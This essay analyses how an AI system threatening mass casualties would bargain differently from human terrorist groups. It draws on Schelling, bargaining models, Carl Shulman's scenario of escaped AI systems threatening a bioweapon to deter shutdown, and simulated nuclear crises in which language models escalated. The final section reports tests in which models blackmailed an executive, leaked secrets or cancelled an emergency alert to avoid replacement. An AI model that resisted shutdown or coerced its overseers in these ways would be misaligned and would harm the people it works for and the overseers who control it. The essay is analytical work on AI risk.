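# How an AI-directed coercer would differ from human terrorists in bargaining

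## What a threat is worth, and who is being compared

A coercer uses threats to make a target, usually a government, do something or stop doing it. Terrorist groups have coerced governments by taking hostages and by offering to end a bombing campaign in return for a concession. An AI system with the means to cause mass casualties could in principle attempt the same. Like any human group, it would have to convince the target both to believe the threat and to believe that giving in will help.

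An AI system attempting coercion might be able to wait longer than a human group, might not mind its own destruction, could run as many copies at once, and could bind itself to a threat or a promise in software. But a government might distrust its messages or fail to understand its goals. The system would also have no recognised standing as a party to a settlement, and officials or voters might refuse to deal with a machine at all.

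Nobody has documented an AI system coercing a government with a threat of mass casualties, and few authors have directly compared such a system with a terrorist group. The comparison therefore has to draw on bargaining theory, research into human terrorism and tests of current AI systems, and much of it is inference.

### Coercion, threat and promise

The standard account of coercion comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military practitioners, traces the subject's present form to *Arms and Influence*, whose opening chapter separates coercion from brute force. A party that uses brute force takes what it wants if it is stronger than the target, while a coercer leaves the decision with the target and tries to change what the target prefers.

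Coercion therefore works best when the coercer never has to do the harm. Schelling remarks in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a kidnapper who collects the ransom and returns the victim unhurt has still carried out a kidnapping. The target must expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving way. If a victim expects to die whatever he does, Schelling writes, "the prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice."

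A coercive demand combines a threat of harm if the target refuses with a promise of restraint if it complies. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic moves, defines a threat as a pledge to make the other side worse off and a promise as a pledge to make it better off, each conditional on what that side does. When a threat fails, the coercer must either bear the burden of carrying it out or lose credibility. People who make threats tend to neglect the promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener assumes that standing still is safe, and Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observes that ordinary blackmailers find this assurance hard to give. A victim who pays once has no proof that the blackmailer will not come back.

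How hard it is to make a threat work depends on the demand. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop the target from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make the target act. A deterrent threat asks for nothing new, and each day without an attack confirms the coercer's promise to do no harm if the target complies. A compellent threat leaves the target unsure how much it must do, by when, and whether another demand will follow. It is also hard to make credible when the threatened harm is large. Schelling argues that someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless another person moves will struggle to convince them, because only throwing the bomb would prove the intention, and by then the damage is done.

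Terrorist demands are mostly compellent, meaning that they require the target to do something, such as release prisoners or withdraw troops. An AI system that threatened harm only if humans tried to shut it down would be making a deterrent threat, which requires the target only to hold back, and its task would be easier for that reason alone. A human group that demanded only that its sanctuary be left alone would have the same advantage, so any comparison between AI and human coercers has to hold the demand constant.

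### The human baseline

Schelling's 1982 article on nuclear terrorism in *International Security* opened with a forecast that an organisation other than a national government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, if not then, in the 1990s (reproduced in Farley, *Nuclear Terrorism*). Schelling treated such a weapon chiefly as a means of influence. Marrs's 1994 US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Nuclear Terrorism*, cites the article for the point that a group's lack of territory changes the dynamics of nuclear strategy but not its basic usefulness.

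In *Who Will Have the Bomb?*, Schelling (1984) contrasts the terrorists of his time, who in his view often had more passion than perseverance, with any organisation able to build a nuclear bomb. Such an organisation would need brains, money, teamwork and discipline, so it would have time and reason to think about what the weapon was for. He also argues that little separates terrorism from ordinary statecraft, since deterrence is passive terrorism on a grand scale, and people call it blackmail when they are the ones being threatened.

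In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) considers how a terrorist group that built a nuclear bomb would decide what to do with it. Building the bomb would take many scientists, technicians and machinists, working in seclusion for months with little to talk about except what it might be good for. Having helped build it, they would feel entitled to a say in its use. Over weeks of argument, they would conclude that its best use was influence. Schelling expected that they could prove they had the bomb without detonating it. If so, it would give them something of the status of a nation, and they might prefer to threaten military targets and keep the bomb intact. He presents this conclusion as a hope as well as a prediction.

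Part of this is hard to apply to machines. Schelling expects restraint to come from a large staff who argue with one another. An AI system might need far fewer people, or might employ people who did not know what they were working for, so the argument would never take place. The system might still decide on restraint alone, since a weapon already used has no bargaining value left. But that would depend on its goals and reasoning rather than on a feature that every capable human group would share.

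Marrs goes further than Schelling on one point, arguing that terrorists would have a significant advantage over states in a nuclear crisis because states could not easily find anything to retaliate against. If he is right, human groups already have some of the strength that people tend to attribute to AI systems, and the gap between the two is narrower than comparing an AI system with a state would suggest.

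Schelling's 1982 forecast failed. Writing 29 years later, in a passage that Farley quotes, Schelling noted that no terrorist organisation was known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, and that none of his knowledgeable colleagues had found his expectation outlandish. Farley asks why those experts did not see in 1982 the practical obstacles that look fairly clear in hindsight. The same question applies to AI scenarios, which also rest largely on expert judgement of what sounds plausible. Because there is no case of nuclear coercion by a human terrorist group, the evidence about human behaviour comes from hostage-taking, bombing campaigns and other violence on a far smaller scale.

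Much of that violence is not bargaining at all. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), distinguish five strategies:

- **Attrition:** the group imposes costs on an enemy government until it changes a policy.
- **Intimidation:** the group punishes people in a population it wants to control, to show that the government cannot protect them.
- **Provocation:** the group tries to draw the government into indiscriminate retaliation, which wins the group supporters.
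- **Spoiling:** the group attacks in order to wreck a peace process between the government and more moderate leaders.
- **Outbidding:** the group uses violence to prove to its own public that it is more committed than its rivals.

Attrition is coercion of a government in Schelling's sense, and intimidation is coercion of a population. In the other three cases, the group gains from how people react to the violence and makes no demand that the government could meet to stop the attacks. A fair baseline for an AI-directed coercer is therefore a human group engaged in attrition or explicit extortion.

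A bargain needs some overlap of interests. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that if each side took its greatest pleasure in the other's pain, the two would simply go on hurting each other. Trager finds in *Deterring Terrorism* that relations between states and terrorists are adversarial but often not zero-sum, so a deal is possible in many cases. The comparison here excludes any group or AI system that wants mass death for its own sake.

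### The AI-directed coercer

An AI-directed coercer is an AI system that sets the demands and decides whether to carry out the threat, with or without human helpers. A human group that uses AI to draft messages or plan operations is still a human coercer, because people choose what to demand and when to stop.

An AI system that directs human followers, whether believers in its cause or hired hands, is a borderline case. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches risks from advanced AI, describes how a system with stolen funds could contact people electronically and pay them to act under false pretenses. The system would still count as the coercer as long as it kept the decision, which can be tested by asking who could call the attack off. If the followers could refuse to carry out the threat, or could carry it out against the system's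 wishes, they would share control, and the target would have to work out whose promise it was being offered.

An AI system might also pose as a human group. In the interview, Patel imagines a system that presents itself to a foreign government as the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, and asks for a server farm. Such a system meets the definition, but the target would respond as it does to criminals. Any reluctance to negotiate with machines would not affect its response until someone exposed the disguise. The AI system also could not gain credit for its patience or its many copies, because it could not mention them.

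In Shulman's main scenario, an AI system, or a group of cooperating systems, has escaped human control and has a biological weapon able to kill most people in the world. Governments discover that the systems are misbehaving and consider destroying the server farms they run on. The systems openly threaten to use the weapon if that happens. Shulman claims that they would then be "playing at the level of the superpowers", in a relation like mutually assured destruction, and that a government deals with a power able to destroy its country quite differently from how it deals with a rogue citizen engaged in crime.

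Patel objects that if the AI's real aim is to take over, a government should recognize this, and losing most of the population might be better than losing all power to the AI. Shulman answers that the choice would not look like that at the time. The government would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to go on living, perhaps to catch up, with promises of good treatment that "may or may not be true". He says the threat would give the AI influence and hold off countermeasures, but he does not claim that it would be enough for a takeover on its own. The AI could also offer inducements, such as advanced technology for countries that had fallen behind. He adds that such systems might care little about losing individual copies.

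The scenario is hypothetical, and its premises are demanding: the AI systems already share an aim hostile to humans, have defeated the security around them, and have a working weapon. It extends Schelling's picture to a larger scale. Schelling's terrorists acquire "something of the status of a nation" with one bomb or a few, while Shulman's AI could threaten every nation at once. Its demand that humans refrain from interfering appears to be a deterrent one.

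### The structure of the bargain

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon to examine whether a change of scale, or of species, alters the logic of bargaining. Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. They can divide it by agreement or fight for it. Fighting destroys a share c of the pot, and A wins what remains with probability w. War is worth w(1 − c) to A and (1 − w)(1 − c) to B.

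Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and that war destroys a fifth of the pot. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any agreement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, if A wins with probability w and war destroys a fraction c of the pot, both sides prefer any agreement that gives A between w(1 − c) and 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c). The width of that range is c, because by agreeing the two sides save what war would destroy.

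In this model some deal always beats fighting, so breakdowns in bargaining need explaining. Goldstein concentrates on two explanations from Fearon and later writers. One is an information failure, in which the sides disagree about the odds, perhaps because one is bluffing. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B thinks the odds are even, A wants at least 0.64 and B at least 0.4, which add up to more than the whole pot. The other is a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it.

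Goldstein means his analysis to cover a single superintelligent system, a swarm of identical weaker ones acting together, and a union or government of differing AIs. He assumes that the structure of these agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing, but does not test this. He also limits the analysis to systems with roughly human levels of power, because an overwhelmingly stronger party would lose almost nothing in a conflict. Much of his paper concerns what is unusual about AI systems, such as how hard it is to measure their capabilities or interpret their plans.

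The two positions fit together if a peculiarity of AI matters only to the extent that it changes some quantity in the bargain. An opaque system matters because it makes the odds harder to agree on. Being made of silicon also makes them harder to agree on, because, as Goldstein points out, biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an AI system, and it is hard to predict how other attacks would carry over. If the quantities are clear, any difference between machines and human terrorists that does not change someone's estimate of them can be set aside. Fearon's pot does not fit a threat of mass harm well, since a coercer who carries out the threat usually wins nothing by doing so. A simpler calculation from the target's side works better.

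### When a target complies

The calculation starts from Schelling's remark that coercion is possible when doing what the coercer demands would be less bad for the victim than the pain the coercer can cause. It must also account for doubt, because a target is never certain that the weapon exists, that refusal will bring the harm, or that compliance will prevent it. Six quantities are enough to do this.

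| Symbol | Meaning | Human case |
|---|---|---|
| L | the target's loss if the threatened harm happens | 1000 |
| k | the target's belief that the capability is real and that the sender controls it | 0.5 |
| p | the chance, if the capability is real, that the harm follows refusal | 0.6 |
| q | the chance, if the capability is real, that the harm comes even after compliance | 0.1 |
| S | the extra cost of yielding to this particular party, such as the precedent set and the political price | 50 |
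| D | the direct cost to the target of meeting the demand | to be found |

If the target refuses, its expected loss is kpL. If it complies, it pays D + S for certain and still faces an expected loss of kqL, because the coercer may cheat or lose control of the weapon. A risk-neutral target, meaning one that treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 1000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 100, complies when

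D + S + kqL < kpL,

which rearranges to the compliance rule:

**D + S < k(p − q)L**

In the human case, the target's expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1000 = 300. Complying reduces this to 0.5 × 0.1 × 1000 = 50, a saving of 250, but yielding to terrorists adds a separate loss of 50. The target will therefore meet a demand of at most 200, at which it is indifferent between complying and refusing.

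All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured k or q for a real terrorist threat on this scale, and any units will do as long as L, D and S share them. The example is useful for seeing which way a change moves the result, and roughly by how much.

The threat and the promise count equally in the rule. A coercer who raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 can extract 250 instead of 200, and so can one who lowers q from 0.1 to zero. If q is as high as p, the right-hand side is zero and the target refuses every costly demand, however large L is. Because S is positive, the target starts refusing before q reaches p. In the human case, p must exceed q by more than 0.1 before the target would grant even a demand that cost it nothing directly.

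A larger weapon helps the coercer only if the other terms stay the same. With L at 10,000 and the other terms unchanged, the largest demand the target would meet rises to 2450. But Schelling's point about the large bomb suggests that p may fall as L grows, because the target doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If p dropped to 0.12, the largest demand met would be 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000 − 50 = 50, less than with the smaller weapon. In his superpower comparison, Shulman in effect assumes that p does not fall this way, or that L is so large that a small difference between p and q is enough.

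The rule describes one decision at one moment, but a real target can stall, and a real coercer can wait, set a deadline or come back with a new demand.

It also treats refusal as passive, but a government that refuses the demand, or pretends to consider it, will usually be searching for the weapon. Suppose that the government has an even chance of finding and disabling the weapon before the harm occurs, that the search costs nothing, and that complying would mean giving the search up. The expected loss from refusing then falls from 300 to 150, and the largest demand the government would meet falls from 200 to 50. If the search provokes the attack, the advantage of searching shrinks or disappears.

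Finally, the rule treats D as a fixed loss, although some concessions make the coercer stronger. A ransom can pay for the next operation. Shulman's AI asks for non-interference, which would do humans little immediate harm. But as he describes it, the AI would use the time to build robot infrastructure that could survive without humans, and would then need the bargain less than they did. Goldstein treats such shifts in power as a leading cause of war. A target that foresaw one would have to include in D its weaker position in every later round, so conceding to a demand that looked minor might cause a greater loss than the rule allows.

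## Patience and deadlines

The compliance rule gives the largest demand a target would meet, 200 in the human case, but the two sides could settle on anything below that. Where they settle depends partly on which side would lose less by waiting. Even though an AI system does not age or tire, whether it would win a waiting game depends on what else could happen to it in the meantime.

### Why the patient side gets more

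Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pot worth 1. The party receiving a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and makes its own in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each party values a gain less the later it arrives. A party with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, values a gain one round from now at nine-tenths of the same gain today.

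The best offer for the proposer is the smallest one that the other side would rather take than wait. Let x be the coercer's share when the coercer proposes, y the target's share when the target proposes, and d1 and d2 their discount factors. By refusing, the target could get y one round later, which is worth d2·y to it now. The coercer therefore offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, the target keeps y = 1 − d1·x when its turn comes. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

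**x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)**

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division in which neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. The parties agree on it in the first round because both can foresee what waiting would bring.

In the following cases, the target's factor is 0.8 throughout. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Coercer | Discount factor | Share if the coercer proposes first | Share if the target proposes first |
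|---|---|---|---|
| Human group | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| AI system that is safe while it waits | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The same AI system with a 30% risk per round of discovery or replacement | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The AI system's discount factor of 0.69 is 0.99 multiplied by 0.7, its chance of surviving to the next round, because it must survive to benefit from a later gain. If the coercer gains as much from a concession as the target loses, the first-proposer shares of 200 are about 143 for the human group, 192 for the AI system without this risk, and 90 for the AI system with it. A risk of about 9% per round would lower the AI system's discount factor to the human group's 0.9.

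The calculation for the hunted AI system includes what the system loses if the target finds it, but not what the target gains. This omission is reasonable if a successor would take over the threat. If discovery would end the threat, the target would keep the whole amount being bargained over. That gives the target more reason to stall and lowers the AI system's share as first proposer from 0.45 to 0.33.

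Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each party a fixed amount. If the party with the lower cost proposes first, it takes everything. If the party with the higher cost proposes first, it keeps only an amount equal to its opponent's cost for one round. A small difference in running costs, such as guards and safe houses for a human group or rented servers for an AI system, would then determine who gets almost everything.

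The target's patience matters as much as the coercer's. If the target's discount factor is 0.8, each round of delay reduces what it could gain from a settlement by a fifth. A bombing campaign could have that effect, but a single unused weapon might not, because the target loses little by talking if nothing happens in the meantime. If the target's factor is 0.999, even an AI system with a factor of 0.99 would get a share of only 0.09. A coercer that wants something handed over therefore has to make delay harmful to the target, through repeated attacks or a deadline. A coercer that demands only non-interference, as in Shulman's scenario, does not have this problem, because nobody interferes while the talks continue.

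In Rubinstein's model, the parties do nothing to each other between offers. In a real standoff, the coercer can harm hostages, and the target can search for the weapon or cut off supplies. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the payoffs during disagreement depend on what both sides do. They found that if the parties are patient enough, several outcomes may be possible, including wasteful ones in which rational, fully informed parties delay settling. The length of the delay depends on what they can do to each other in the meantime, not on the discount factor. The share of 0.96 therefore applies only when the parties do nothing to each other between offers, and an equally patient AI system could do much worse in a violent standoff.

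### What wears human groups down

In 1992 David Rapoport, a political scientist, estimated that perhaps 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year, and other researchers repeated the figure for decades. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked this estimate against the eight largest global data sets, which cover 1968 to 2013. Depending on the data set, 25% to 74% of groups did not survive beyond their first year, averaging 52% across the data sets. In four data sets, 35% to 78% of the groups that outlived their first year ended before their tenth.

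The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a group. Smaller data sets probably miss obscure groups that collapsed quickly, while larger ones may count aliases and cells as separate groups. When Phillips left out three of the smaller data sets, the average first-year failure rate rose to 68%, still well below 90%.

A failure rate of 52% over a year is about 6% a month if the risk is spread evenly. The 30% risk per round in the table is much higher than that if a round lasts a month, and the AI system would have only about a 1% chance of surviving the year. If a round lasts a year, the AI system is safer than the average terrorist group. Any comparison of how long the two sides can hold out therefore depends on the length of a round.

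The average group is also a poor comparison for an AI system, because the disciplined organisation that Schelling thought a nuclear bomb would require would probably be more durable than most. In Phillips's data, 33% of left-wing groups ended within a year, compared with 17% of religious groups and 12% of ethnic ones. A rate of 12% a year is only about 1% a month. These figures measure a group's risk of ending and do not show whether its leaders felt hurried.

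Holding hostages wears people down much faster. The captors have to feed and guard their captives, often while surrounded and short of sleep, and a captive who dies has no bargaining value. Police negotiators take advantage of this by prolonging the talks. They exchange small favours such as food for small concessions and try to keep the captors talking until deadlines pass, expecting surrender to become more attractive as the captors tire.

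This tactic would be much less effective against an AI system that threatened to use a weapon, because the system would have no captives to look after and would not need sleep. It might still work if the system depended on human helpers, who could get tired or frightened and abandon the operation.

### How long an AI system could wait

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, lists patience, commitment and speed of action among the advantages that make up an AI's bargaining power. In his model of humans and AI systems dividing resources, an AI with no concern for humans and enough bargaining power leaves them no more than what they would have if talks failed, or what it must give them to keep them useful. Mohseni assumes bargaining power grows with capability, and says this is not a result of the model.

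An AI system does not age or tire, but it can still be discovered. It also needs computing power, which an owner can switch off or a supplier can refuse to provide. Developers also keep replacing older models with newer ones. In the interview with Patel, Shulman suggests that AI systems could compete over when to attempt a takeover. Some would prefer to act early because they expected later generations to replace them, or because humans might discover them if they waited.

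A system loses little by being replaced if it expects its successor to pursue the same goals, so its discount factor can stay close to 0.99. If developers would train the successor to pursue different goals, replacement is about as bad for the system as discovery. A developer may be unable to retire a system running on stolen computers, but the people searching for it could still weaken its position by using newer models.

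Shifts in power, which Goldstein counts among the causes of war, create the same pressure to act early. As Mohseni notes, a side in decline has reason to move first if it doubts that a stronger rival would honour the present deal. An AI system that expects newer ones to overtake it is in this position. But if the AI system is growing stronger, the target is under pressure to act. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, humans halt the AI's development whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than the present one, even if both sides lose something they could have shared. A growing AI system therefore has less reason to act early, but its growth may provoke the target into doing so.

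Shulman also says that an undetected AI system would have a strong reason to be patient, because humans would keep building the factories, robots and server farms that it could later take over. But to coerce anyone, the system has to announce a threat, which gives the target a reason to search for it and to stop building things it could use. Years of patience in hiding would therefore be weak evidence of how long it could hold out in an open standoff.

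Fast thinking does not solve this problem, because it does not change the pace of the outside world. A system that reasoned a hundred times faster than a person could do nearly two years' worth of thinking in a week. It could answer an offer within seconds, but it could not make the target reply. A cabinet would still take days to meet and couriers would still have to travel, while investigators kept searching.

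Thinking faster could make an AI coercer less patient. Suppose it discounted the future by 1% for every week's worth of its own thinking, and did a hundred weeks' worth in each bargaining round of one calendar week. Its discount factor per round would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and its share as first proposer would fall to 0.28. It is unknown whether any AI system would count time this way.

### Time preference in language models

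So far the AI system's discount factor has been an assumption. Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a method from behavioural economics. They ask a model to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and look for the point at which it switches.

In *EconEvals* (2025), models chose on behalf of a user between $100 immediately and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. If a model's answers were consistent enough, the researchers calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted them. In other trials, they told the model what interest rate the user wanted, to check whether it could apply a given rate correctly. This design measures how patient a model is with someone else's money, which may differ from how patient it would be in pursuing a goal of its own.

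*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses forced choices, and treats an option's value as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. Economists have standard curves for how this weight falls over time in humans, but the paper leaves open whether other curves describe AI systems better. It treats the stability of a model's preferences across contexts as something to test. Rubinstein's formula needs that stability because it uses one fixed discount factor for each party.

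Some models have no single discount factor to put into the formula. A consistent decision-maker should choose the later reward more often as the extra money increases, and less often as the delay gets longer. Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show this pattern, including several variants that reason before answering. Two of the weaker performers, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, are small, so larger models may do better. A target could not easily work out how long a model that chooses inconsistently would hold out.

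A model's answers may also reflect human habits. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's explanation of how it had chosen between up to 20 cents sooner and 20 cents in four weeks. The model replied that it had no preferences, no inherent sense of time and no use for money, and that it had estimated a plausible answer from research on human impatience. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it actually reasoned. But language models learn from human writing, so a coercer built on one might copy human impatience.

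These experiments involve small sums, and nothing happens to the model if it waits. They do not support the claim that AI systems are naturally patient, but they cannot rule out that a future system pursuing a long-term goal would be.

### How deadlines change behaviour

A deadline gives the target a reason not to delay, but it also puts pressure on the coercer, which must act when the time runs out or lose credibility. A reputation for patience can then be a disadvantage, because a target that believes an AI system could easily wait another month may expect an extension. Under the compliance rule, a fall in p from 0.6 to 0.4 would cut the largest demand the target would meet from 200 to 100. A hunted AI system could set a more believable deadline, since it might not get another chance, although the target would also have more to gain by stalling.

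Simulated nuclear crises provide some evidence of what AI systems do as time runs out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see what the other was choosing. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory would win.

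| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically escalated to threats against cities or beyond, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The other two models' average escalation hardly changed, so the deadline effect came largely from GPT-5.2.

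GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In two games, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply soon after Gemini had referred to GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. In one it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and in the other a final warning that it was preparing a strategic strike. Both became all-out war only because the simulation sometimes raised a player's choice at random to imitate accidents. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately. If an AI-directed coercer behaved like GPT-5.2, a target that had watched it hold back for weeks could badly underestimate p on the last day.

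Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them.

Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games could also explain much of their reluctance to concede. Models gained territory by escalating, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario the models were told that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that followed its instructions closely would have had little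 reason to concede.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of other scenario details. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models. All three models have since had successors. No humans played the same games, so the results cannot show whether people would have become more or less aggressive as time ran out. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

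A simulation of this kind can show that a model's restraint is conditional, and that tests without a time limit may miss how the model behaves near a deadline. But it cannot establish how often an AI system with a real weapon would use it at a deadline, because the models were playing leaders whose personalities and fears Payne had written, and they had nothing of their own at stake.

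## Whether an AI coercer can be deterred by destroying it

A government facing a human coercer can usually threaten to kill or imprison the people responsible. If the coercer is an AI system that does not mind its own destruction, threatening to destroy it gives it no reason for restraint. The system's own threat also becomes easier to believe, because fear of retaliation does not hold it back, so p rises.

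In the human case, p was 0.6 and the largest demand the target would meet was 200. If an AI's indifference to being destroyed raised p to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the largest demand would rise to 0.5 × 0.8 × 1000 − 50 = 350.

But fear of retaliation also gives a coercer a reason to keep its promise. A human group that takes a concession and attacks anyway can expect the government to hunt it down. An AI system that does not care about being hunted down has one less reason to stop after the target has complied. If q also rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the largest demand would be 200 again. Indifference therefore helps the coercer only if it has another reason to keep its word, such as wanting to make further bargains.

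Losing the counter-threat also matters before bargaining starts, because a government that can credibly promise to destroy anyone who threatens it may never receive a threat.

### Who dies and who bargains in human groups

Some human attackers are also willing to die. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 and found that 95% belonged to organised campaigns. He argued that the groups wanted to force a foreign power, usually a democracy, out of territory they regarded as their homeland. An attacker's death makes the threat of further attacks more believable, because it suggests that punishment will not deter the next volunteer. Pape linked six of the eleven campaigns that had ended by 2001 to significant concessions.

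Scott Ashworth and colleagues objected in 2008 that Pape had studied only cases in which suicide attacks occurred, so his data could not show what makes such attacks more likely. Assaf Moghadam argued in 2006 that Pape's explanation fits local campaigns against an occupier better than the transnational attacks of al-Qaeda and the movements it inspired.

Neither objection affects a simpler point in Pape's work, that the people who bargain seldom carry out the attacks and so rarely die in them. Even if many attackers are fanatical, he argues, the leaders who recruit and direct them act strategically, and many go to great lengths to stay hidden. The group gains a higher p from its attackers, but the government can still threaten its leaders, and governments often do try to kill them. An AI-directed coercer might have nobody the government could threaten in this way.

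### Shulman's argument from training

In the interview with Patel, Shulman argues that mutually assured destruction may deter hostile AI systems much less than it deters states. Developers constantly start and end copies of a model during training, and Shulman expects the goals that persist through this process to place little weight on the survival of any one copy. A group of such systems could consider a war worthwhile if some copies survived with the means to carry on. Patel compares this to ants, whose workers readily die to save the queen because she passes on their genes.

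Shulman offers no experimental evidence for this argument, and it has a gap. Developers adjust a model's weights according to how well it performed, whatever happens to the copy afterwards. Ending the copy is not in itself a penalty, so training may do little to shape a model's attitude to being switched off. Language models may also have absorbed a fear of death from human writing, just as they may have absorbed human impatience.

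Even a system with no concern for its copies would need computers, electricity, and people or robots to maintain them. A nuclear war or a pandemic could take all of these away. Shulman says that an AI system could fight such a war and still reach its goals only if it had isolated facilities able to make the tools that make other tools, and so gradually rebuild an industrial economy. He calls this a very extreme technological demand, since making computer chips alone involves huge supply chains. The facilities would have to be very large unless the AI first developed more compact manufacturing than exists today.

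Until then, mutual destruction would wreck the AI system's own plans, so the system would have reason to avoid it even without any fear of death. Once such facilities existed, Shulman thinks nothing would stop the systems from destroying as much as they could outside those facilities.

The same dependence makes the largest threats harder to believe. An AI system without these facilities that threatened to kill most of humanity would be threatening the people who keep its computers running. A threat against a single city would not have this weakness, so for some time an AI's smaller threats might be more believable than its larger ones.

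### Missing limits on escalation

States at war often hold back because each side has something the other could destroy in return. Goldstein argues that this restraint may be missing in a conflict with AI systems. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

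Schelling argued that enemies form shared expectations about limits by relying on conspicuous stopping places, which he called focal points. A coastline is one, and so is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides can cross them, because each can then retaliate in kind. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or territory, and no civilians either, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Humans would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians. The computers that run the AI systems may also be inside human cities, so attacking them could endanger those civilians.

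Like an AI system, a terrorist group often has no cities or territory, which is why Marrs thought states would struggle to retaliate against one. An AI system therefore differs more from a state than from a terrorist group in this respect. But members of human groups usually have families and often depend on a community that could suffer in a wider war. Group members also recognise the same limits as their enemies, even when they choose to break them.

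Goldstein suggests several ways of creating the missing counterparts. One, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is a published price list that would match each human city to a particular cluster of computers. Another is to give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could settle on its borders. Both would work only if the systems valued what they stood to lose. A system with backups elsewhere might accept the loss of a computer cluster.

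### Models that acted to avoid replacement

If Shulman is right, being switched off should matter fairly little to AI systems, but several experiments seem to show the opposite. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of 16 language models from several developers. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company (Salib 2025, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*). Many versions of the test gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

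In the blackmail scenario, the model read that an executive named Kyle planned to wipe it and install a new version. It also found evidence that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. Other scenarios tested whether a model would leak company secrets, or cancel an emergency alert while Kyle was trapped in a room running out of oxygen.

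| Scenario | What the model faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Replacement | 79% to 96% of runs, across five leading models |
| Leaking secrets | A conflict between its goal and the company's plans, with no threat to the model | 4% to 100% of runs, across 16 models |
| Cancelling the alert | Replacement | About 60% of runs on average, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 |
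| Control versions | No threat of replacement | No blackmail, and one leak by one model in 100 samples |

Anthropic itself called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025). The researchers had also ruled out gentler options, so models had to choose between accepting replacement and doing harm. Salib expects that many would have tried persuasion first if the emails had not shown it failing. But when the researchers prompted models to consider whether they were in a test, the models misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected a test. The results could therefore understate how much the same models would misbehave if they believed the situation was real.

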